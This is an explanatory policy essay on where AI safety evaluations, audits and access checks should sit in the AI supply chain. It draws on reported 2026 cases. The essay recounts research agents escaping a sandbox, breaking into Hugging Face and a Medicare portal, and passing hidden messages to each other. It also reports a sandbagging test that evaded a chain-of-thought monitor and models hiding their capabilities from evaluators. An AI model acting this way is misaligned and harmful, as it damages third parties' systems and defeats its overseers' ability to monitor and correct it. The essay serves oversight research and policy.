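# Where in the supply chain AI safety evaluations and access checks should be located

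## The AI supply chain and the checks that can be placed along it

An AI model usually passes through several organisations before it reaches its users. One company trains the model, another may run it, a third builds it into a product and a fourth deploys that product, sometimes in another country. These organisations and the links between them make up the AI supply chain. People working on AI governance have not agreed where along this chain a model should be tested for safety, where access to it should be checked, or who should do either.

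Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, treat the chain as a network in which an "upstream" organisation supplies something that a "downstream" one needs for its AI work. Starting from 36 model developers, they ran automated searches through news reports, press releases and company blogs and found about 9,700 actors, including chip makers, data-labelling firms, investors and public bodies. Private deals do not appear in such documents, so the real network is presumably larger. Safety tests and user checks mostly apply to the part of the chain that begins once a model exists.

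### From training to use

In a hypothetical supply chain, a company in the United States trains a large language model. A cloud company runs the model on its machines and sells access to it. An Australian software firm uses that access to build a triage assistant, which reads a nurse's notes on a new patient and suggests how urgently a doctor should see them. A hospital in Melbourne buys the assistant for its emergency department.

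The American company is the developer, and the United States is the country of development. The cloud company is the host. The Australian firm is the application builder. It writes the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every request), connects the model to patient records and adds its own filters. The hospital is the deployer, because it uses the system in its own service, and Australia is the country of use. The nurse is the user. The patient never uses the system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls such a person the recipient, someone who experiences the AI's action without taking any part in producing it.

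Sources use these terms differently. Reed and colleagues would call the Australian firm in this example the "deployer" and the hospital a professional "user". The EU's AI Act refers to model providers, system providers and deployers (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). These correspond roughly to the developer, the application builder and the hospital. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, a "deployer" can be a firm that uses AI internally or one that sells an AI product to the public.

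One organisation can also hold several roles. Cen and colleagues point out that OpenAI is a research laboratory, supplies models to other firms and operates its own chatbot. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) distinguishes systems that a company builds in-house, systems that call another company's model over a connection, and systems that a supplier builds or adapts for a particular customer. In the first case, one firm holds most of the chain. In the other two, the chain can branch, and the developer may not deal directly with the organisations that use its model. In one entry in Cen and colleagues' dataset, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's Azure cloud. A language model extracted this entry from a news article, and it describes the arrangement when the article appeared. The arrangement matters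 for anyone who wants to check customers because Microsoft, the host, had the contract.

Brown also gives a British example similar to the Melbourne one. A company sells NHS hospitals a tool that looks for cancer in lung X-rays. The tool includes a voice-recognition model, bought from another firm, that lets doctors dictate comments. The medicines regulator assesses the tool for safety. The regulators for data protection, equality and care quality can ask for data sheets and model cards, which are short documents describing a dataset or a model. Most of these regulators therefore see only documents about the underlying models.

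### Weights, hosted models and open-weight models

Where checks can be placed depends largely on who holds a model's weights. These are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or train it further.

When a model is hosted, its weights stay on the developer's or host's machines. Customers send text through an application programming interface (API) and get text back, without needing to see how the model works. The company running the model can refuse a customer, replace one version with another, or shut the service down.

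An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the risks of such a model spread across borders irreversibly after release, and its safeguards are relatively easy to remove. Release is therefore the developer's last chance to prevent harm. If the Australian firm had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own servers, it would have been the host as well as the application builder, and nobody upstream could have cut it off.

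Open weights let outside examiners study a model directly instead of asking for permission. But Neumann and Singh (2026) note in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that the software a company builds around an open model can remain opaque.

### Two kinds of check

A safety evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards hold. It may be a set of virology exam questions, or a study of whether novices who use the model get further on a laboratory task than novices who don't. For the Melbourne assistant, evaluators might feed in a thousand old triage notes and count how often the software missed a stroke.

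An access check controls who may use a model, which version they get, and for what purpose. The cloud company might ask the Australian firm for proof of registration and a description of its product. The developer might reserve a less restricted version for trusted partners, meaning organisations it has selected for early or fuller access. The hospital might give logins only to triage nurses. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models lists access controls and staged deployment among the safety measures developers might take.

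Safety evaluations use information about the model, while access checks use information about the customer, and the two can be done at different points in the supply chain. A worrying evaluation is still a reason for a stricter access check, and a model that any customer can obtain needs safeguards that hold against any customer. An access check also requires someone who can refuse access. A tester can evaluate an open-weight model years after its release, but by then the developer can no longer keep anyone from obtaining it.

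### Designing a test, running it and judging the result

Evaluating a model involves three tasks: designing the test, running it and collecting the evidence, and deciding what follows from the result, for instance that the developer may release the model, must fix it first, or may sell it only to certain customers. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses much the same division to compare nine auditing regimes in other industries. In US aviation, public bodies take a large part in all three tasks. For radio-frequency devices in telecommunications, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and a public body assesses the auditors. The comparison shows that different bodies can do these tasks in practice, but not which arrangement catches more faults, because the study did not measure effectiveness.

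For the design of tests, the fullest scheme comes from Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, who describe four approaches:

- A government testing office, such as the UK AI Security Institute, develops the evaluation itself. It is independent of the companies, can keep information secure and can use classified material. This is expensive, though, and does little to build up expertise elsewhere.
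- The testing office develops the evaluation jointly with contracted experts. It gains specialist knowledge and keeps oversight, at the price of coordination costs.
- Public bodies, foundations or AI companies fund third parties to develop evaluations on their own. That encourages experiment and replication, with weaker quality control and less public accountability.
- The AI company develops the evaluation. It has the expertise and the model, and the work costs less, but the company has an interest in a favourable result.

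To decide who should develop a given test, Thurnherr and colleagues first ask who is capable of developing it, and then which of those candidates are fast and independent enough. They assign tests of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons to government, because these may need classified knowledge and deep access to the model. A study of whether a model helps people work with unclassified biology needs neither, so they would fund several third parties to do it, and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can verify.

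The separation has limits, because reading a result correctly can require detailed knowledge of the test's design. Some methods also involve long trial and error with one model to bring out what it can do, so the designer needs nearly the same access as the person running the test. Access must also match the threat. If outsiders will be able to retrain an open-weight model for harmful ends, the test's designers must be able to retrain it too. Because weights can leak, Thurnherr and colleagues suggest evaluating some closed models as if their developers were going to release the weights.

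None of the four approaches has application builders or deployers design the tests, which is unsurprising in a scheme about testing models. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) offers a framework for testing applications. It also warns that such tests could shift the burden away from the developers of the most advanced models, whose own evaluations they should complement, not replace.

### What a checker can see from each point

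Reed and colleagues describe how knowledge is spread along the chain. Developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not how customers will use the models. The firms that adapt models are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they customise them for the settings in which harm occurs. The organisations at the end of the chain understand their own use best but may never hear of faults found upstream. According to Neumann and Singh, each party can generally see and control only what it directly manages. *Position is Power* (2025) documents this problem in the instructions given to models, where each organisation in the chain can add a prompt that the others do not see.

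Applied to the five points of the Melbourne chain, this gives roughly the following picture.

| Point in the chain | What a checker there can see | What it can stop | What it cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, training data, unreleased versions, known failures | The release; for a hosted model, later access too | What others add to the model, and how people finally use it |
| Host | Customer accounts, volume of use, and traffic as far as contracts and privacy law permit | A customer's access to its own service | How the developer trained the model; what happens to outputs; copies running elsewhere |
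| Application builder | Its own prompts, filters and data connections; the model's behaviour inside the product | The product's launch, or its sale to a given deployer | Training data and upstream prompts; how staff will come to rely on the product |
| Deployer | The real setting, the staff, the cases and many of the outcomes | The purchase, or use for a particular task | Faults known upstream but not passed on; unannounced changes to the model |
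| User | One case and the output for it | Acting on that output | Nearly everything behind the screen |

Testing offices and independent auditors (private bodies, separate from the developer, that examine its models or practices) have no row because they are not part of the supply chain. They need access at one of these points, either with the permission of whoever controls it or under a law that compels access, and they can examine only what is visible from there.

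A sensible way to divide the work is to give each task to whoever is best equipped for it. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) assigns each task to the party whose information or capability is sufficient for it or substantially greater than that of others in the chain. The developer therefore runs the tests for dangerous capabilities that need direct access to the model. Builders and deployers use the information they receive from upstream, ask for more where they need it, and report problems back. Gardhouse and colleagues see an efficiency case for doing some of this work upstream, because stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data is more reliable at the model than in every separate product. They also hold that a developer cannot foresee every risk that arises once someone connects the model to particular tools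 in a particular workplace.

Some faults may escape checks at every point in the supply chain. Neumann and Singh imagine a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee types that he feels overwhelmed, a database retrieves his messages about late nights and deadlines, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. The model then writes a crisis response, and a passing complaint about stress leads to a formal report. Each component may have worked as its maker intended. The example is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence of how often such failures happen, but it shows why a product can be unsafe even when its model has passed a safety test.

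### Accountability, verification and sovereignty

Even when the party best equipped to run a check runs it, others still have to decide whether to rely on it. Three standards help them decide. To illustrate these, suppose the assistant in the Melbourne emergency department rates a man with a heart attack as able to wait, and he dies in the waiting room.

Accountability concerns who answers for a failed check. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes an actor answering to a forum, which questions and judges it and can impose consequences such as punishment. The consequences are essential, and publicity is a weak substitute for them. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to US securities filings and found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of them. Securities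 law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so the figure reflects one channel of disclosure and does not prove general concealment. Still, a patient's family in Melbourne could not rely on such filings to learn of earlier failures. They would also face what Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the accountability horizon, the limit on how far along the chain any one party can see. The hospital might sincerely blame the software firm, which might sincerely blame a change in the model.

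Verification concerns whether others can confirm the result of a check. Suppose the developer had publicly reported that its model recognises medical emergencies. An Australian examiner would want the test questions, a record of how the developer ran them, and access to the version the hospital was using. Without these, the examiner could only take the report on trust. Even repeating the test may not be enough, because researchers have shown that people can prompt or train models to hide particular capabilities during an evaluation, as Thurnherr and colleagues note. Verifying an access check would mean confirming that the host had looked into its customer, which is hard without seeing the customer's file.

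Sovereignty concerns whose decisions are binding. Cobbe and colleagues list cross-border supply chains among the difficulties for accountability, together with regulatory arbitrage, in which a company places its activities where the rules suit it best. If an American testing office examined the model and found nothing wrong, Australia would not have to allow the assistant in its hospitals unless it had agreed to accept that finding. Australia could forbid the hospital to use the assistant but would find it much harder to make a company in the United States retrain the model. If the developer or the American government withdrew access, the assistant would stop working in Melbourne, whatever the Australian authorities thought of its safety.

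## The case for checking at the developer

The argument for checking at the developer usually begins with what the developer knows. In comments gathered for *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain*, a 2024 report by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, supporters argued that developers make the critical early decisions about a model and have privileged knowledge of it. The research group ARC added that testing a model only in the form its developer means to deploy isn't enough, and that a thorough search for dangerous capabilities also requires permission to fine-tune the model, or train it further.

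Test results can depend heavily on which version of a model is examined. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the ordinary version completed 2.4% of tasks that involve proving that a software flaw can be exploited. The same model completed 92% with Daybreak Blue, a form of access with looser restrictions for people who defend computer systems. An outside examiner with an ordinary customer account would have learned that the safeguards mostly worked, but very little about what the model could do with looser ones. Anthropic also released its September model in two forms with different levels of safeguards, according to its *System Card* (2026).

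Developers can also check a model before release, when application builders and deployers don't yet have it. Developers already run unreleased models as agents, which carry out tasks on their own using software tools, and in 2026 some of these agents broke into other organisations' computers. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them, so a test that finds a serious problem a month later comes too late to prevent copying.

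With a hosted model, one correction reaches every customer. OpenAI attached a monitor to all uses of Astra that involve tools. The monitor reads the model's chain of thought, the working it produces before it answers, and can halt an agent that seems to be exceeding its instructions. The Melbourne hospital could hardly build such a monitor itself, because customers see at most a summary of the chain of thought. A faulty correction also reaches every customer, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the company's safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

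Some of NTIA's commenters wanted the opposite. The Center for Data Innovation argued that regulators should concentrate on operators, who make the most important decisions about how algorithms affect society. That is largely right for the triage assistant. The argument is much less persuasive for a model that can break into a hospital's computers, because the model has that ability before any hospital buys anything. The case for checking at the developer is strongest for dangers like this one.

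### How OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's check starts from a threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", so someone has to judge.

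OpenAI began testing the model well before release. On 7 August, after several days of internal evaluations, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. Under the framework, that possibility calls for safeguards even when only employees use the model. OpenAI encrypted the stored copies, monitored every run in which the model used tools, and required new versions to pass an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model stays within its instructions) before staff could use them. It paused work that did not comply.

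OpenAI first tested Astra on 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra got full marks, but the result was suspect because in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled from its training. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws.

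Experts then had Astra attack a real browser, supervising for safety but giving no hints. It broke in after 29 hours. When the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In tests by Irregular, an outside security firm, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, but Irregular recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI nonetheless used its discretion to take the more cautious view, concluding that Astra had reached the Critical level.

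In tests of its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests written to get around its training, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also built "honeypots", decoy targets that a model could attack instead of solving its assigned task. Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked them in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. Six days after release, OpenAI amended the system card to explain how the honeypot test related to Astra's training and to warn that an absence of failures does not establish reliable behaviour in other settings.

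In one experiment in the card, testers told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor reading its chain of thought caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect such underperformance if the model attempted it covertly. Astra was following instructions, and the experiment gives no reason to think it deliberately underperformed in the capability tests. But the result weakens the card's other results, because those tests measure a model's full ability only if the model is trying, and even the developer, with all its access, now has trouble confirming that.

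OpenAI based its decision to release the model on an internal report about the safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group used the report to make a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI published a summary without the details that might help attackers. The summary appeared on 3 September, the day the model was released, so a customer or a foreign government could not have used it to object beforehand. OpenAI had set the threshold, run most of the tests and judged the result, and it stood to earn money if the result was favourable.

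### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

OpenAI's own tests in the summer of 2026 provide the best evidence both for checking models during development and against leaving the checks to the developer. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks. The models ran in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability.

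The agents got out through Artifactory, a program that OpenAI had installed to supply them with software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to their tasks. They found users' credentials exposed on the internet and used them between 11 and 13 July to enter Hugging Face's production systems, where they ran code on 41 server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

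Most of the breach was the work of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a check at the point of release would not have covered it. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the incident, but it had switched them off for the test. Because the breach was a by-product of a safety evaluation, testing more models without safeguards would also require stronger sandboxes.

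OpenAI had warnings. On 8 May an agent given an impossible spreadsheet task tried to attack Artifactory to reach the internet. By 26 May others had succeeded, and around then an internal team noticed that agents were leaving each other messages and getting online. On 27 June a security alarm went off. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In early July the agents overloaded Artifactory, and the staff who investigated found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the program offline, repaired what it had found and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day agents were on the internet again. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these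 as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while investigating a new alarm, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because an intruder had taken them. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day.

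The Australian case began earlier but became public later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from documents that the government tabled in parliament in November. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal that another agency, Services Australia, runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent read internal files and settings and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

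OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using a mailbox for tips from the public. About 55 of the 84 days between the break-in and the email passed before OpenAI had a record of what its agent had done, and another 29 passed before it told anyone in Australia. The company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It has since conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI published a framework for reporting such misbehaviour on 16 September, together with six cases.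 The Australian case was not among them, and OpenAI puts cases that affect third parties on what it calls its "Slow Track".

The agency was also slow. Its staff checked the mailbox once a day, found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and notified Australia's cyber intelligence agency on 15 September. Only OpenAI had the records that revealed the cause. This supports checking at the developer, because an Australian inspector looking at the portal might have found an intruder but would have struggled to identify it as a model on a research task in another country.

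The developer's use of its records is harder to defend. During the June alarm, the people who could stop the run worked for the company that wanted its results. In August, the company that knew about the Medicare break-in also stood to be embarrassed by it. The company told Hugging Face on the day it recognised its own part, but Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public and was comparing evidence with OpenAI. Services Australia had no such evidence to compare and waited four weeks to be told.

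OpenAI also limited what outsiders could review. It asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates excluded the warnings in May and June.

A second developer, Anthropic, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Both developers have large security teams, yet they failed to contain their own tests within a few months of each other.

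### What California and New York require

American state law has begun to require some of these previously voluntary practices. After vetoing a stricter bill in September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which they wrote in response, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Developers would publish more about their models, and others would check what they published with the help of outside evaluators, protected whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful events.

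California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, followed in September 2025 and has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must:

- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it;
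- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models;
- report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

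The act also protects employees who report serious dangers. It does not require an outside audit or official approval of a release. It is stronger on trust than on verification, the two parts of Bommasani and colleagues' formula.

New York's RAISE Act resembles it. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours, and the act sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee them. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to apply to the events of the summer.

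SB 53 was in force that summer, but it may not have done much for Services Australia. Most of the act's categories of critical incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face agents arguably came near this, but on the published facts the Medicare agent probably did not. Even when an incident is reportable, the report goes to officials in California, not to the people whose server the agent entered. Information Age reports that Australia has since announced plans for a regulator that could penalise developers for failing to notify it "rapidly".

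The fines are also modest. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the heaviest duties. A developer must follow its published framework but may rewrite it, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

### Competitive pressure

That freedom to rewrite matters because a developer that delays a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. If nothing but its own safety check can stop a release, the developer may weaken the check just when following it would lose the most business. Two decisions in 2026 give conflicting evidence on this.

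In February Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework. Under the old version, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new one, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A serious argument for this condition is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones carry on, and the world may be no safer. But accepting this argument means accepting the objection, because the company's response to a failed check then depends on how close its rivals are.

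A later revision of the same policy changed a threshold from models that could significantly help people make novel chemical or biological weapons to models that could substitute for scarce, world-leading experts. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls the new threshold strictly harder to cross and objects that Anthropic's system card presented the change as a clarification. Zvi is hostile to the change, and his criticism doesn't show that competition caused it, but Anthropic did change a threshold used to evaluate its own models.

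In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters relayed this from the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision was expensive, because the product was finished and the market was crowded, and it came from the sort of internal check that sceptics expect to give way. OpenAI had also paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach and held back its largest run until 28 August.

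OpenAI's decision is a weak test of restraint under competition, though, because news of it came on 28 September, within days of the Australian prime minister's public complaint about the Medicare portal. Another agent that exceeded its scope would have hurt OpenAI far more that month than a late product, so its commercial interest may have favored the same decision as its safety check. Anthropic's change is better evidence about the ordinary case, because it is a standing rule for future decisions, whereas OpenAI made one decision and could decide differently about the next model.

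Together the two cases suggest that competition does not always override a developer's own check, but that outsiders can't predict when it will. To rely on OpenAI's decision, they would need to know what score GPT-6.1 Astra got, what score would have been good enough, and whether the company set that threshold before it saw the result. Both companies promised in September to let outside evaluators work within their organizations, which might let someone other than the developer see those numbers.

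## The case for independent auditors and government testing offices

Many people who work on AI governance think a developer shouldn't be the judge of its own model. Some would give that role to private auditors, some to government testing offices, and others would divide the work between them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways that developers' own checks go wrong. Close-knit teams can fall into groupthink and dismiss their own doubts, and safety staff may come under pressure to approve a model in time for its launch. An adviser whom the developer hires and briefs can help with groupthink. Commercial pressure is harder to avoid, because it affects any examiner whom the developer can choose, deny information or decline to invite back.

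### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues come from more than twenty organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which specialise in examining AI models and would get more work if the proposal were adopted. They define an audit as work in which outsiders use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to assess its systems and practices against standards. Testing a chatbot through an ordinary account doesn't meet this definition, though the tester may learn a lot.

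These audits take place at the developer. The proposal leaves out companies that only build on other firms' models, because an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. For the Melbourne triage assistant, that would mean first auditing the American developer, then separately examining the product in its hospital setting.

The auditors would look at the whole company, because a developer keeps many models at once, including research versions and versions for particular customers. An auditor can assess the flagship model correctly and still miss a dangerous one. The Hugging Face breach, six months after the paper appeared, was largely a case of this kind.

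An auditor's access limits what they can conclude. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model questions and read its answers. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the chain of thought, and white-box access includes the weights. Auditors may also need training data, logs, internal documents and conversations with staff. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

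| Level | Length and access | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could miss | Estimated cost and readiness, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; several versions of the model through an API, with the option of switching filters off; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Capabilities that only skilled testers can bring out; practice that differs from the paperwork; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000; possible already |
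| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; gray-box access, samples of training logs, internal safety documents, interviews across departments | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more; early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, training data, relevant internal messages, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampered monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
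| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The paper recommends it as a minimum for all developers near the frontier, and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading ones. Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 would probably bring most of the practical gain. At AAL-1 an auditor mostly accepts the company's account of its own tests, while at AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of them, reads the release checklists and decision records, and might learn whether the company fixed its threshold before it saw the score. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement with each other.

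The cost estimates are very uncertain, as Brundage and colleagues admit, but even the highest is small for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing. Staffing is a tighter constraint than money. The paper estimates that the specialised non-profits and government institutes that evaluate the safety of frontier AI have only a few hundred full-time staff in total. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20.

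These evaluators often work in poor conditions. They may have only days or a few weeks with a model, and tight limits on how many questions they can send it. Developers have updated models in the middle of an evaluation, which invalidates the earlier results. Developers also often won't promise not to train on the test questions, and training a model on them makes the test unreliable for evaluating that model again.

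If demand for audits grew faster than the supply of auditors, audits would probably be quick and shallow. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an accreditation scheme, and a supervisory body that would inspect auditors' work and could withdraw their credentials. Their model is the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. This precedent is only partly reassuring because, as they acknowledge, audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, and the public tends to believe that a clean audit guarantees more than it does.

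### Audit bills in Illinois and California

Voluntary audits cover only the developers that agree to them. State legislators have taken up audits in Illinois (SB 315) and California (SB 813 and AB 1405).

The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let California's attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself in court if its model caused harm. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency, and would have let the public report an auditor's misconduct.

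SB 813 relied on a reward rather than a penalty, so its value would have depended on how hard the certificate was to get. Brundage and colleagues take no position on legal protection for audited developers in general, but they warn that giving broad protection in return for a shallow audit by unqualified people would leave almost everyone worse off. The kind of auditor registration in AB 1405 would have helped a little, since a public register makes it easier to see who did an audit, but registration alone doesn't show that an auditor is competent.

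A state that requires audits also has to decide what standard auditors should apply. Under a law like California's SB 53, an auditor could confirm only that a company had kept the promises it chose to make. The number of qualified auditors also limits what a state can require. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to independent external evaluations, but only as far as they can find qualified evaluators.

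### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Outside evaluators have usually received the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no such test could have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while only the developer's staff are using a model. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use, which a tester who receives only the model can't examine. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. The paper proposes that evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee.

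Anthropic pledged to do this in September 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match it. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will receive some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on the task, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. The four have quite different jobs:

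- Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or on their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
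- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the aim as finding out how well those evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing what its trainers wanted.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training and help OpenAI's researchers to debug them.

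Critics quickly pointed out that this was less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and that Transluce may see only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the evaluators' own announcements support much of the criticism.

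OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. That reasonably describes a pilot, but not what Altman pledged. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September, and did not mention Altman's promise.

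Of the four audit levels, continuous access to internal messages about safety appears only at AAL-3, so Altman had promised something close to that level. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 at best. The agreements fall short of it and look more like parts of AAL-2. They allow months of work and access to some internal documents, but only on topics that each evaluator settled with OpenAI beforehand.

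The rule about talking to staff may matter most. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. Employees with something awkward to report would probably hesitate. During the June alarm at OpenAI, an embedded evaluator would have wanted to hear from anyone who disagreed with letting the run continue, preferably without the company present. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

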